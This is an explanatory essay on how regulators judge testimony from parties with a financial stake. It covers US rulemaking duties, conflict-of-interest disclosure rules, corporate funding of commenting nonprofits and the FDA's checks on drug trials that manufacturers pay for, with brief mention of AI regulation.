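# How regulators weigh testimony from parties with a financial stake

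## What interested testimony is and what a regulator must do with it

Interested testimony is evidence, prediction or argument that a rule-maker receives from someone who stands to gain or lose money from the outcome, or from someone that person pays. The gain or loss is the witness's stake. Examples include a drug company's trial of its own drug, a carmaker's estimate of what a new brake standard will cost, and a professor's letter that a chemical manufacturer paid for. In most safety rulemakings, the largest stakes belong to the regulated parties, the companies that would have to obey the rule. But rules also make money for others, such as a firm that sells pollution filters or a company whose rival the rule would hold back, and their testimony is interested too.

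Regulators hear a great deal of interested testimony and could not do their work without it, but they must judge how much it should influence their decisions. Regulators of drugs, chemicals, cars and tobacco have faced this problem for decades. It now arises for artificial intelligence too, because the companies that build the most capable systems, and their investors, have views on the rules that would bind those companies.

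### How a US agency makes a rule

Congress often writes a safety law in general terms and leaves the details to an agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency's rules can bind companies as firmly as a statute. The default procedure is notice-and-comment rulemaking, and the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes its stages.

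The agency first publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and names the legal authority for it. It then takes written comments, typically for at least 30 days and mostly through the website Regulations.gov. The proposal, the supporting studies and the comments all go into the docket, the public file of the rulemaking. After reading the comments, the agency may change its proposal. It publishes the final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and replies to the comments. The rule generally cannot take effect for another 30 days. A White House office reviews significant rules before publication. For the economically largest ones, the agency must show that the benefits justify the costs, so its calculation can include a company's estimate of its own compliance costs. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court may strike it down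 if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers or skipped a required step.

Agencies don't always have to take comments. For example, they can issue guidance documents without doing so, and they can go straight to a final rule where the usual process would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest.

In the United Kingdom, a department typically publishes a consultation paper, invites written responses for some weeks and then publishes a government response. In a legislative hearing, a committee picks its witnesses and questions them aloud, and it does not have to answer them in writing.

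### The duty to consider and to answer

Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, requires an agency to let "interested persons" submit "written data, views, or arguments" and to consider the relevant matter in them. This gives people with something at stake a right to comment, and the section contains no instruction to give their comments less weight.

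Nothing in the section expressly tells the agency to reply, either, as a commentator in the Yale Journal on Regulation notes. Judges, mostly in the lower courts, added that duty. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit wrote in *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* that the chance to comment is "meaningless unless the agency responds to significant points". The Supreme Court stated the same duty in 2015, in a passage that appears in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), a set of procedural advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. According to USLegal, a legal reference site, agencies need only answer relevant comments that would require a change in the rule if true, raise a significant issue or challenge a basic premise. These tests all concern what a comment contains, not who sent it.

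In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend an EPA rule for the parties who had sued, because EPA had offered no reasoned response to a warning that came partly from industry. EPA had proposed a single plan to cut ozone-forming pollution in 23 states. It chose the required controls by finding the point beyond which more spending would make the air very little cleaner, and it calculated that point on the assumption that all 23 states would take part. Commenters, including the Portland Cement Association, a trade body for cement makers, warned that EPA would have to redo the assessment if some states dropped out. EPA responded with a clause that kept the plan in force for whichever states remained. Court orders then removed 12 states, which accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions that EPA had planned to address.

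The majority allowed that a good response might exist; EPA had just not put one in the final rule. The applicants' compliance costs did come up, as a harm to consider in deciding whether to suspend the rule, but the majority did not treat those costs as a reason to doubt the comment. (The four dissenters thought the objection underdeveloped and the record against it, so judges can disagree about when a comment has earned a fuller reply.)

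Agencies often cite a comment in order to reject it, which helps them build a record that will survive a lawsuit. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

It seems that an agency may consider who is speaking. In a comment to the Administrative Conference of the United States, the law professor Nina Mendelson argued that a commenter's identity can supply critical context, as when a wheelchair user writes about a proposed disability regulation. The Conference accepted a version of this when it warned that a false name can make a comment less valuable as information, especially if the commenter claims first-hand knowledge. If identity can add to a comment's value, it can presumably also reduce it.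 But the Conference expressly declined to address what role particular types of comment should play in a decision. Agencies have a firm duty to read and reply to comments, but much less guidance on how to weigh them.

### Why the best-informed witness is often the least neutral

The regulated party often holds the only good data on its own product. Wagner (2021), a law professor at the University of Texas, told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that agencies must base protective standards on the available science but lack the money and time to do the research themselves. They often depend on studies by the companies they regulate, and sometimes Congress designed the statute that way. Those companies have an interest in the result, which can affect how they design a study, whom they hire to run it and which findings they publish or pass on. Wagner also pointed to the "funding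 effect", a statistical association between a private sponsor and findings that favour the sponsor's product.

Outsiders who might catch a problem in a company's studies often cannot see the studies. Some agencies ask companies only for summaries, and trade-secret protections cover much of the rest. Wagner testified that under the federal pesticide statute, members of the public can read the underlying safety studies only at EPA's headquarters, and only after EPA has made its decision.

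An agency can have too much information as well as too little. Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the advantage that well-resourced participants gain by submitting large volumes of technical material that agency staff must work through. How often this happens is an open question. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI dockets, which included requests for information as well as proposed rules. For a given length of comment, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. These results offer some reassurance about flooding, at least in AI, but none about withholding, because a count of citations cannot detect data that a company never submits.

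Wagner herself was speaking in favour of a reform bill, and a sceptic might ask why her position should count as less of a bias than a pay cheque. A Scottish judge took roughly that view in *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco*, a smoker's lawsuit that he decided in 2005. He thought the tobacco company's well-paid experts less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had given their careers to the research. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, disagree. They argue that scientists cannot shed their training or convictions, and that those convictions push different people in different directions. People can usually give up a financial tie, however, and it pushes them consistently towards the payer's side. A sponsor with enough money can also bias a whole body of published research, as tobacco companies did with second-hand smoke.

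Bero and Grundy seem right about the direction of bias, which matters a lot to a regulator, who can allow for a bias that always runs one way. Their argument does not establish that any given unpaid expert is more accurate than any given paid one.

### Checkable claims, predictions and arguments

A submission usually mixes several kinds of content, and a financial stake affects each differently. In the 1977 cable television case, for example, the Federal Communications Commission had restricted the films and sports that pay-cable channels could show, on the theory that cable would otherwise buy the best programmes away from free television. The broadcaster ABC, which stood to gain from limits on its cable rivals, gave the Commission a formula for estimating how much cable could spend on one film. It multiplied the number of American households expected in 1980 by a chain of percentages: those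 with a television, those with cable, those whose cable system offered a pay option, those who would take the option, and those who would watch a particular film. The result was about 1.5 million homes. At $2.25 a home, with 35 percent passed on to the film's supplier, cable would have about $1.2 million to spend on the film. A network might pay $1.5 million for two showings of a blockbuster, or $1 million for a somewhat less appealing film. ABC and other broadcasters concluded that cable would inevitably buy up much of the best programming.

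A regulator can check a claim about what networks recently paid for films by asking for the contracts and accounts. ABC's financial stake is a good reason to check, though it can't replace checking. Once the regulator has seen the contracts, ABC's motive is no longer relevant to whether the claim is accurate. But a claim can pass a narrow check and still mislead. Bero and Grundy report that industry-funded studies tend to favour the sponsor even when their methods meet high standards, and suggest that the bias may enter through the choice of question, the actual conduct of the study or incomplete reporting. A regulator who has verified only one favourable number is still trusting the company not to have left out unfavourable ones.

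ABC's assumption that 15 percent of the homes offered pay cable would subscribe by 1980 was a prediction, so nobody in the mid-1970s could look it up. Most statements about what a rule will cost or cause are also predictions, which no one can test until the rule is in force. A regulator can examine the assumptions and ask how the witness's earlier forecasts turned out, but it always has to take some of the forecaster's judgment on trust, and that is where a financial stake should matter most.

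ABC also inferred, from comparing cable's budget with the networks' spending, that cable would win the films. That inference is an argument, and a reader can judge it on its merits without knowing that ABC owned a network. The D.C. Circuit found no support in the record for ABC's figures, but concluded that even if they were all accurate, the inference did not follow. ABC had compared cable's income in 1980 with what networks had spent in earlier years. It had also compared one side's income with the other side's spending, which reveals little if the broadcasters could afford to spend more. There was evidence that they could, since television stations had earned a 20 percent return on sales in 1969, against 8 percent for manufacturing as a whole.

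Attacking a speaker does not refute the speaker's argument, and philosophers call the attempt *ad hominem*. This is a familiar objection to discussing motives at all, and it succeeds for legal and policy arguments. If a company's lawyer says that a statute gives the agency no power over a product, the lawyer's fee has no bearing on whether that is true. The objection is much weaker for a report or a forecast, because the witness is asking people to take something on trust, so it is fair to ask whether there is good reason to trust the witness. Most arguments in a docket also rest on factual premises, which regulators should treat as claims or predictions and judge separately from the reasoning.

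### Excluding, discounting and refuting

Regulators who distrust a witness can do three quite different things, which people often run together.

Exclusion means refusing to hear a witness, or barring them from a role such as a seat on an advisory panel. An agency can rarely refuse to hear someone in notice-and-comment rulemaking, because it must consider relevant comments from interested persons generally. Where exclusion is possible, it carries risks. Bero and Grundy describe an analysis of experts whom the US Food and Drug Administration kept off advisory committees over "intellectual" conflicts of interest. In every instance the committee decided in industry's favour, and the agency had never excluded anyone on these grounds for supporting a product.

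A regulator discounts testimony by giving it less weight because the witness has a financial stake. The discount is separate from any fault the regulator finds in the evidence itself, and the testimony may still be true. If a manufacturer says a rule will cost a billion dollars, discounting the figure leaves the regulator less certain of the cost but is no evidence that the rule is cheap. It is hard to decide how large a discount should be. A stake can also be a reason to give testimony more weight. When a company reports that its own product is dangerous, it makes a statement against interest, which deserves more belief than usual, other things equal.

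Refutation means showing that a claim is false or that a conclusion does not follow. The judges refuted ABC's formula and did not need to consider ABC's motives to do so. Refutation is the strongest of the responses and usually takes the most work, which may be why critics of industry so often point to motive instead. An agency that answers a substantive objection only by observing that the commenter would lose money has not refuted the objection, and it probably has not met its duty to respond either. EPA's reply in the ozone case failed because it also did not address the point raised.

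### Two ways to go wrong

A regulator can give interested testimony too much weight. If the Commission had relied on ABC's formula, it would have restricted one industry based on a rival's untested forecast, and the court said that any conclusion drawn from the formula would be arbitrary. In safety regulation, the more common mistake is to accept a company's assurance that a product is harmless or that a fix is impossible. The agency then issues a weak rule or none, and people get hurt.

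A regulator can also dismiss something true because the person saying it has a stake. The cement makers had an obvious reason to want EPA's plan stopped, but they were right that states might drop out. Nothing in the opinion shows that EPA ignored them for that reason, but an agency that routinely dismissed such comments would miss warnings like theirs. It would write rules that are needlessly expensive or fail in practice, and courts would block some of them, leaving the public unprotected in the meantime.

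With a fixed body of evidence, a regulator who guards harder against one of these errors will commit more of the other. Which is worse depends on the hazard. Better checking is the main way to reduce both, and it suggests a rough order of work:

1. Find out who pays the witness, and decide what role the witness may have.
2. Check the data that the company produced. Pharmaceuticals offer the fullest record of how to do this.
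3. Judge industry-funded studies where the science is in dispute, as it often is with chemicals.
4. Test predictions of cost and impossibility against what happened later, as the histories of automobiles and vinyl chloride allow.
5. Decide how large a discount the stake justifies.
6. Give reasons for the discount that a court will accept, a problem that tobacco regulators know well.
7. Go back afterwards and see whether industry comments changed the rule.

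These steps developed around companies that make physical products. Investors who oppose rules on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are one step removed from the regulated party, and their claims rely heavily on prediction. Two further questions are whether the same steps suit these investors and whether regulators should apply those steps just as strictly to witnesses who would profit from the rules.

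## Finding out who pays a witness and deciding what role the witness may have

A regulator has to find out who pays a witness before it can allow for the witness's financial stake. It then has to decide what role the witness may have in the decision. A toxicologist who consults for a chemical company, for example, could be allowed to vote on an expert panel, advise the panel without a vote, or only give evidence to it, as any member of the public can.

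### What to ask, of whom and when

Several organisations have drafted questions for people who submit evidence, and the drafts overlap a good deal. Combined, they come to about five:

1. Who employs the witness, and on whose behalf is the witness speaking?
2. Who paid for the research or analysis behind the submission?
3. What other financial ties does the witness have to anyone the rule would affect? Consulting fees, payment as an expert in lawsuits, and shares or share options all count.
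4. Did the researchers have the right to design the study, interpret the data and publish the results without the sponsor's approval?
5. Did anyone with a stake review the submission, or contribute to it, before it arrived?

The last two questions are about control, which a regulator who asks only about money will miss. Suppose a company pays two toxicologists to study the same solvent. One may publish whatever she finds, while the other's contract lets the company block publication. Both would name the same funder. But when the second toxicologist's reassuring study arrives, the regulator cannot tell how many worrying ones the company withheld.

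The regulator should ask everyone these questions, including organisations and witnesses who favour the rule. An advocate who has never taken a drug company's money may work for a charity that depends on it. The answers are most useful when they arrive with the evidence, while other participants still have time to respond. Members of an advisory committee should answer before they join and again before each meeting, because their clients and shareholdings can change.

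The question about outside review came up in a dispute over hexavalent chromium, a toxic metal compound. A firm called ToxStrategies presented research at a meeting held by EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a programme that assesses the health hazards of chemicals. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical makers' trade association, had funded the work. Denison and McCormick (2014), two staff members of the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), wrote in *EDF's recommendations for IRIS conflicts-of-interest disclosures, and the strong precedents for them* that the Council had also played a highly influential part in it. They wanted IRIS to require everyone who registered for a meeting or sent in a comment to name their funders and disclose whether any interested organisation had contributed to or reviewed the submission. They wanted these disclosures included on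 the agenda and slides and mentioned briefly aloud.

### The ACUS recommendation

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) had already given official backing to much of this in June 2013, when it adopted Recommendation 2013-3 on the use of science by agencies. Paragraph 11 deals with conflicts of interest, and ACUS made four points in it:

- Agencies should require conflict-of-interest disclosures for all scientific research that anyone submits to inform a licence, a rule or another decision.
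- The disclosure should resemble those that some scientific journals require, such as the form used by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. (That form has entries for grants, consulting fees and stock.)
- Where the law permits, it should also identify whether the researcher had "the legal right without approval of the sponsor" to design the study, collect the data, interpret the data, and write up and publish the report or the full dataset.
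- If someone other than the lead researcher controlled the design or publication of the study, the agency should disclose that fact and specify what kind of control it was.

Under the last point, the agency must tell the public which studies a sponsor controlled, as well as file the researchers' forms.

ACUS can only advise, and agencies, Congress and the courts decide whether to follow its recommendations. In *Conflict Disclosures for Regulatory Science*, the Center for Progressive Reform lists similar earlier calls from the Bipartisan Policy Center and the Keystone Center, and complains that most agencies still did not require the disclosures that leading journals had required for decades. The comparison is awkward for the agencies because they may use a study to decide how much of a chemical people can breathe, while a journal only publishes it.

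Paragraph 11 also has a gap, because ACUS limited the recommendation to the natural sciences, mathematics, statistics, computer science and allied fields. That clearly covers a toxicology study but seems to leave out an economist's forecast of what a rule will cost. Regulators have to take more on trust with a forecast than with most studies, so it would make sense for the disclosure to cover forecasts too.

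While ACUS was still working on the project, the law professor E. Donald Elliott had urged it to address undisclosed funding. He had earlier suggested that agencies write rules of practice on disclosure for scientists who appear before them. He also praised a book that Wagner wrote with Thomas McGarity for recognising that industry, other interest groups and sometimes agencies themselves distort science. That is a good reason to have everyone fill in the same disclosure form.

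### OSHA's voluntary request

Three months after ACUS acted, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried a weaker version. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica* (2013) proposed limiting workers' exposure to silica dust to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, about half the existing limit for general industry. Grinding concrete and sandblasting produce the dust, which causes lung cancer and silicosis, an incurable lung disease. OSHA estimated that each year the rule would cost employers $637 million and prevent 688 deaths.

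On the first page, OSHA asked people who submitted studies to name the funders, describe any financial relationships between the investigators and organisations with an interest in the rule, and identify any affected party that had reviewed the findings beforehand. It asked people who commented on its scientific and technical analyses to disclose their own financial relationships and how far an interested party had reviewed their comments. Unlike paragraph 11, the request covered commentary as well as research. It was less demanding about control, because OSHA asked whether a company had seen the findings but not whether it could have suppressed them.

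OSHA's request was voluntary, and the agency promised to consider everything in the record whether or not people answered, but the request still drew objections. Scientific American's *Tougher Regulations on Deadly Silica Dust Trigger Backlash*, an article reprinted from Nature, reports that 16 senators wrote to OSHA that they were very concerned the request raised questions about whether it would prejudge submissions by who sent them. A spokeswoman for their leader, Lamar Alexander, warned of a "chilling effect" on participation. Business groups expected OSHA to attack commenters' motives and neglect the merits of their points, according to Parker Poe's *OSHA Asks Rule Commenters to Disclose Financial Backing* (2013), a law firm's note to clients. They also thought calling the request voluntary was misleading, because a commenter who didn't answer might face accusations about it later.

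David Michaels, the head of OSHA, replied that a scientific journal would ask for the same information. Bero supported him. In her research on tobacco rulemakings, she had found that scientists who opposed the rules often had industry funding, and she argued that agencies need to be able to appraise the studies they receive.

The senators had a point about the chilling effect, which some supporters of disclosure counted as a benefit. Denison and McCormick wrote that their scheme for IRIS could reduce "the flood of industry-affiliated registrants" at meetings. A regulator that wants fewer weak or duplicate submissions may welcome that, but the people who stay away could include some who know things the agency doesn't. The fear of prejudgment seems less justified, because disclosure can cause that harm only if officials treat it as a reason to stop reading, and an agency that did so would risk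 breaching its duty to answer significant comments.

OSHA issued its final rule in March 2016 with the limit it had proposed, 50 micrograms, and the D.C. Circuit rejected the industry's challenges in 2017. Neither result can be credited to the disclosure request, because OSHA proposed the limit before any disclosures and a court can uphold a rule without anyone having examined funding sources.

The silica episode reveals a practical weakness in voluntary disclosure. If a commenter leaves the question blank, officials cannot tell whether the commenter has no ties or chose not to disclose them. The Center for Progressive Reform expected that compliance might be disappointing. Some journals require authors with no conflict to declare that they have none. An agency could do the same and treat a blank as an incomplete submission.

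### What the US House requires of witnesses

House Rule XI requires witnesses before the US House of Representatives to disclose an odd selection of ties. Someone who testifies in a non-governmental capacity must supply a CV and list any federal grants or contracts related to the subject of the hearing from about the previous three years. The list must also include contracts, grants and payments from foreign governments, and it must cover any organisation the witness represents. Since 2021, witnesses have also had to state whether they are a fiduciary (which includes directors, officers and advisers) of an organisation with an interest in the subject.

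The rule does not generally require witnesses to disclose private money. A professor who testifies about a pesticide must report a related EPA grant, but she need not report that the manufacturer paid for her last study unless her relationship with the company makes her a fiduciary. The head of a think tank with an interest in the subject must disclose his position there, but not the think tank's corporate donors. An ordinary shareholder with no seat on the board does not have to disclose anything.

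A safety regulator needs nearly the reverse, because the people with money at stake in most safety hearings are private companies and their investors, while the House rule is most detailed about governments. A committee member can always ask a witness aloud who funds her, but the member has to think of it, and the answer takes time from the substance of the hearing.

### Funding that passes through a nonprofit

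Better forms would still miss money that passes through somebody else. A regulator won't be surprised when a company objects to a rule. But if a medical charity or a civil rights group raises the same objection, the regulator may reasonably take this as independent confirmation and give both comments more weight. A company can therefore gain by funding such a group, as long as the regulator doesn't know.

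There are many anecdotes of this kind, but they can't establish how common the practice is, because people remember and repeat the worst ones. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, the association stopped calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and instead described the evidence as unclear. In a leaked email about funding groups to defend Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, a company executive wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background".

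In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) traced corporate grants to nonprofits that comment on US federal rules. They started with 1,397 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 between 1995 and 2016. Of these, 532 had charitable foundations, which must report every grant above $5,000 to the tax authorities. The researchers used software to pick out the names of organisations that had posted comments on Regulations.gov from 2003 to 2016, then matched the grants to those comments. They ended up with 892 companies and 11,002 grant-receiving nonprofits that had each commented at least once.

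The researchers first found that a company and a nonprofit were 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule in the year after the company's foundation gave to the nonprofit. This is a relative increase from a low base, since any given company and nonprofit seldom comment on the same rule. Because similar concerns could lead to both the donations and the shared comments, the researchers compared each pair with itself over time. A steady shared interest in, say, hospital regulation therefore cannot produce the effect.

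They then used text-analysis software to score how similar two comments were. Comments from a company and its grantee were more alike than other pairs of comments on the same rule, and were most alike in the year just after a grant. The researchers also checked that the paired comments didn't express opposite opinions in similar words.

Finally, they compared the companies' comments with the agencies' discussions of their final rules. When a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion was more similar to that company's comment than to other companies' comments, and the agency was more likely to cite the company by name.

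About 10 percent of the average company's comments were accompanied by one from a nonprofit it had recently funded. On the rules with the largest effects, agencies received three comments from financially linked nonprofits for every five from companies, and roughly half of those nonprofit comments involved a grant from the same year or the year before. The true figures may well be higher, since the researchers could not trace gifts that companies or their executives made directly rather than through a foundation. A company that wanted to hide its influence would presumably give in those ways.

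The similarity scores cannot prove that anyone sold an opinion. Bertrand and colleagues describe two explanations that would both produce the pattern. Nonprofits may change what they tell regulators in exchange for money, or a company may look for nonprofits that already agree with it on a coming rule and fund them so they can comment. A nonprofit's comments resemble the donor's more closely after a grant than at other times, even within a fairly narrow set of issues. The second explanation would account for this only if companies timed their gifts to moments of unusual agreement, which the researchers accept is possible.

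A similarity score also can't prove that an agency was persuaded, because a long rebuttal will share a lot of vocabulary with the comment it rebuts. The researchers claim only that the donor seems to get more attention.

I think regulators can act on these findings without settling which explanation is right.

Even if a nonprofit sincerely holds its view, a company's grant may be the reason it commented, and the regulator never hears from equally sincere groups that no company funded. An official who counts the supportive comments will overestimate how many people outside the industry share the company's opinion.

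The wording of a disclosure question affects which financial ties witnesses report. Under EDF's proposal for IRIS, witnesses would name whoever had paid them to work on the chemical under discussion. A charity with a general grant from the chemical's manufacturer could truthfully answer "nobody". A truthful answer to OSHA's question, which covers *any* financial relationship with an interested organisation, would include the grant.

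### Patient and consumer representatives at the FDA

Indirect funding also reaches people who sit on official committees. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. Most members are scientists, but each meeting usually includes one patient representative and one consumer representative, both of whom can vote. These two seldom have direct financial ties to drug companies, and the FDA's conflict rules focus on direct ties.

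Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. They searched meeting records and the web for advocacy groups in which the representatives were active, then checked the groups' annual reports and websites for drug-company donors in the year of the meeting. At 38 percent of meetings, at least one representative was active in a group with drug-company funding. At 11 percent, a representative's group had received money from the company whose drug was under review.

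Of the representatives with an affiliation, about half of those for patients and nearly three-quarters of those for consumers held a senior post such as founder, director or board member. The figures are probably too low, because the researchers assumed that a group had no drug-company donors if they could not find any. But they did not test whether the ties affected how anyone voted or what they said. A group may also get only a small part of its budget from industry.

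The FDA may already know about some of these ties. Members must fill in a disclosure form before each meeting, and the agency can authorise someone to take part despite an appearance of bias. It does so at 27 percent of meetings but has never published the authorisations. The relevant section of the form, headed "Other Involvements", takes up about 2 percent of it, and the instructions do not explicitly mention ties to organisations. Kanter and Mankowitz recommend rewriting the form and publishing the authorisations. Even if every representative named every affiliation, the public would still have no official way to learn who funds the groups, so the FDA would also need to ask about funding.

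### Voting adviser, invited specialist or outside witness

Once a regulator knows that someone has a stake, it has to choose a role for that person. The main consideration is whether anyone will be able to discount the person's contribution later. An outside witness speaks under her own name, so officials can read her evidence with her funding in mind, though experiments on disclosure suggest they may not do this well. A voting member helps to produce a joint conclusion that carries the authority of the whole committee. Readers can't separate out what a member with a stake contributed to that conclusion, so the regulator should deal with the conflict before the vote.

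Sometimes the people who know most about a product have worked for its manufacturer. Barring everyone with a stake from every panel would be simple, but it could exclude them. Regulators have dealt with this in different ways.

A meeting of an FDA drug committee includes all of these roles. The scientists who vote generally count as temporary government employees, and federal law bars them from matters that would affect their own finances unless the agency grants a waiver. An industry representative on the committee speaks for manufacturers in general but has no vote. The company that makes the drug presents its case as an outside party, and members of the public can also speak. The chair invites the public speakers to disclose their financial ties, but they can speak even if they decline.

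In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that the agency would limit the appointment of regulated companies' employees as committee members wherever the law allowed. They could still attend meetings like anyone else. The agency has limited room to do this on drug committees, because the statute calls for a representative of the drug industry who is not directly affected by the matter at hand. The change also addresses the most visible form of industry influence, since everyone in the room knows whom an industry representative works for, and that person already could not vote. A patient representative whose charity takes the manufacturer's money can vote, and others in the room may not know about the funding.

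The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes working groups to judge whether substances cause cancer. If an expert has valuable knowledge but also a conflict of interest, IARC can bring them in as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists join the discussion, but they may not draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data, or take part in the final evaluation. Observers, including those from industry, have an even more limited role.

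The invited specialist category covers people paid by advocacy groups as well as by companies. When IARC assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, its invited specialist was Christopher Portier, a retired US government scientist who received a part-time salary from the Environmental Defense Fund. The category lets a panel use what someone knows without letting that person write the conclusion, though a persuasive specialist can still sway the people who vote. Tobacco regulators go further, under a treaty that limits their contact with the industry in any role.

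### EPA's bar on its own grant recipients

Conflict rules can also shut out people who have no stake in the outcome. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of EPA, barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. The order exempted state, tribal and local government agencies. It mainly affected university scientists, because EPA is a major funder of research on pollution and health. It did not bar scientists with industry funding, who remained subject to the ordinary conflict rules.

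Pruitt argued that advisers should be independent of the agency they advise. This argument has some merit. A scientist who hopes for another grant might hesitate to tell EPA that its work is poor, and, as Elliott noted, agencies sometimes distort science themselves. But a grant differs from a stake in a rule. A researcher with an EPA grant to study ozone earns the same whether the agency then tightens the ozone limit, loosens it or leaves it alone, while a consultant to a power company has a client that could lose millions. Ethics rules already covered the narrower case in which a committee's work would affect a member's own grant.

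Two courts rejected the order in 2020. For years EPA had let grant recipients serve, subject to the ordinary ethics rules. In a suit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, a federal judge in New York struck down the bar on grant recipients because EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for abandoning that practice. The D.C. Circuit found much the same fault in a suit by Physicians for Social Responsibility, since EPA had not explained why the ordinary ethics rules were no longer good enough.

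Neither court decided that an agency may never exclude its grant recipients, so a court might uphold an exclusion that the agency explained better. The agency would have to identify how the grant could bias the advice and explain why the same reasoning did not also exclude members whose funders would gain or lose money from the rule.

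## Checking safety data produced by the company: pharmaceuticals

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the FDA evidence from trials in patients, and it usually pays for those trials. The FDA therefore relies on testimony from a party with a financial stake for some of its most important decisions. To check that testimony, it demands much closer access to the company's evidence than most regulators get.

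### Why the FDA accepts trials that the applicant paid for

A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, and industry funds an estimated 70 percent of trials, according to figures cited in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom 2024). If the FDA accepted only independent trials, taxpayers would probably have to fund them, including trials of drugs that turn out not to work, while manufacturers kept the profits from the drugs that do.

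The law also puts the burden of proof on the company. Since 1962, a manufacturer has had to show through well-controlled studies that a new drug works before selling it. If the evidence is poor, the FDA can refuse approval, and the company earns nothing from the drug until it submits better evidence. The FDA can therefore set demanding conditions and expect the company to meet them. In an ordinary safety rulemaking, by contrast, missing evidence tends to help the regulated party, because the agency needs evidence to justify a rule.

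### What the FDA demands in return

Before the first patient enrols, the company must send the FDA a protocol, a written plan that names the main outcome and describes the analysis. A company that could pick its main outcome after seeing the results would pick one that looked significant, even if the drug was useless. Suppose a company tests a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes, and counts a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that at least one outcome looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

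Public registration makes it harder to hide trials. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial in advance in order to publish it, and a 2007 federal law requires companies to register most later-stage drug trials. In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani found that among pre-approval drug trials that were not preregistered, the number of results jumped at the threshold for statistical significance. Honestly reported results should be spread smoothly across the threshold, so a jump suggests that someone adjusted the analysis or withheld results that fell just short.

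The FDA also asks for data on individual patients, so that its statisticians can repeat the company's analysis and try others. A company's summary can hide important choices. If 100 patients start a drug, 50 recover and 30 others quit because of side effects, the recovery rate is 50 percent of those who started but 71 percent of those who finished. Someone with only the second figure cannot work out the first. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) describes a comparison of internal company documents with published trials of the epilepsy drug gabapentin. In three of ten trials, the publication reported fewer randomised patients than the company's own research report. A statistician could detect this discrepancy with the full patient list but not from the publication alone.

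Finally, FDA inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trials and compare medical records with the data the company submitted. Inspectors can ask for a patient's hospital chart to check that the patient existed. Reanalyzing the data is unlikely to reveal an invented patient, because the record can look like any other in the dataset.

### Financial interests of the doctors who run the trials

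Like the company, the doctors who treat and assess the patients may also have a financial stake. *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (eCFR, 1998), Part 54 of the FDA's regulations, covers these doctors and other clinical investigators. It applies to any study that the company or the FDA relies on to show that a product works, and to any study in which a single investigator contributes significantly to showing that it is safe. It generally excludes early tolerance studies and large open safety studies at several sites.

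The company must disclose four kinds of interest for each investigator, and the interests of a spouse or dependent child count too:

- Payment that depends on the result, such as a higher fee for a favourable outcome or a royalty on sales.
- A proprietary interest in the product, such as a patent or licensing agreement.
- Shares or other ownership in the company that sponsors the study. Any amount counts if the company isn't publicly traded, and more than $50,000 counts if it is.
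- Other payments worth more than $25,000, such as consulting retainers, speaking fees or research grants. The cost of running clinical studies doesn't count towards this amount, but money paid to the investigator's institution to support her work does.

The thresholds for publicly traded shares and for other payments apply during the study and for a year afterwards. Both amounts date from 1998, and inflation has since lowered their real value, so the rule now covers somewhat smaller stakes than it did then.

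For each investigator, the company must either certify that none of these interests exist or disclose them, along with any steps it took to limit bias. If it can't get the information, it must certify that it tried and explain why it failed. The FDA may refuse to consider an application that contains none of these statements. Requiring a statement avoids the ambiguity of blank responses, which weakened OSHA's voluntary request on silica.

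The rule allows people with a financial interest in a drug to run its trials. The FDA considers the size and type of the interest and how much its value would rise if the agency approved the drug. It also considers whether the study's design gave the investigator much opportunity to influence the result. An investigator who owns shares can do little to bias a trial if she treats a small fraction of the patients, doesn't know who received the drug and is counting deaths, but she could do much more if she ran the whole trial and rated each patient's mood herself.

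If an interest raises a serious question about the integrity of the data, the FDA can take whatever action it considers necessary. The regulation lists four options. For a trial at ten hospitals where one lead investigator owns a lot of the company's stock, they would work roughly like this:

1. Audit the data from her hospital.
2. Ask the company for further analyses, for instance to see whether the drug still works when they leave out her patients.
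3. Ask the company for another, independent study to confirm the result.
4. Refuse to base a decision on the trial at all.

Reanalyzing the trial without the patients of an investigator who owns shares in the company takes little work and is often informative. If the drug performs just as well without those patients, her shares no longer matter much to the overall conclusion. If the benefit disappears, the FDA knows to examine her data more closely.

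Under Part 54, the FDA uses an investigator's financial stake to decide which studies to check more closely, but has no formula for discounting a study because of that stake. This works because the agency has data to check and can make the company pay for more evidence. However, Part 54 does little about the company's own, much larger stake. The company has to name any investigators who are its employees, but it doesn't have to report their individual interests.

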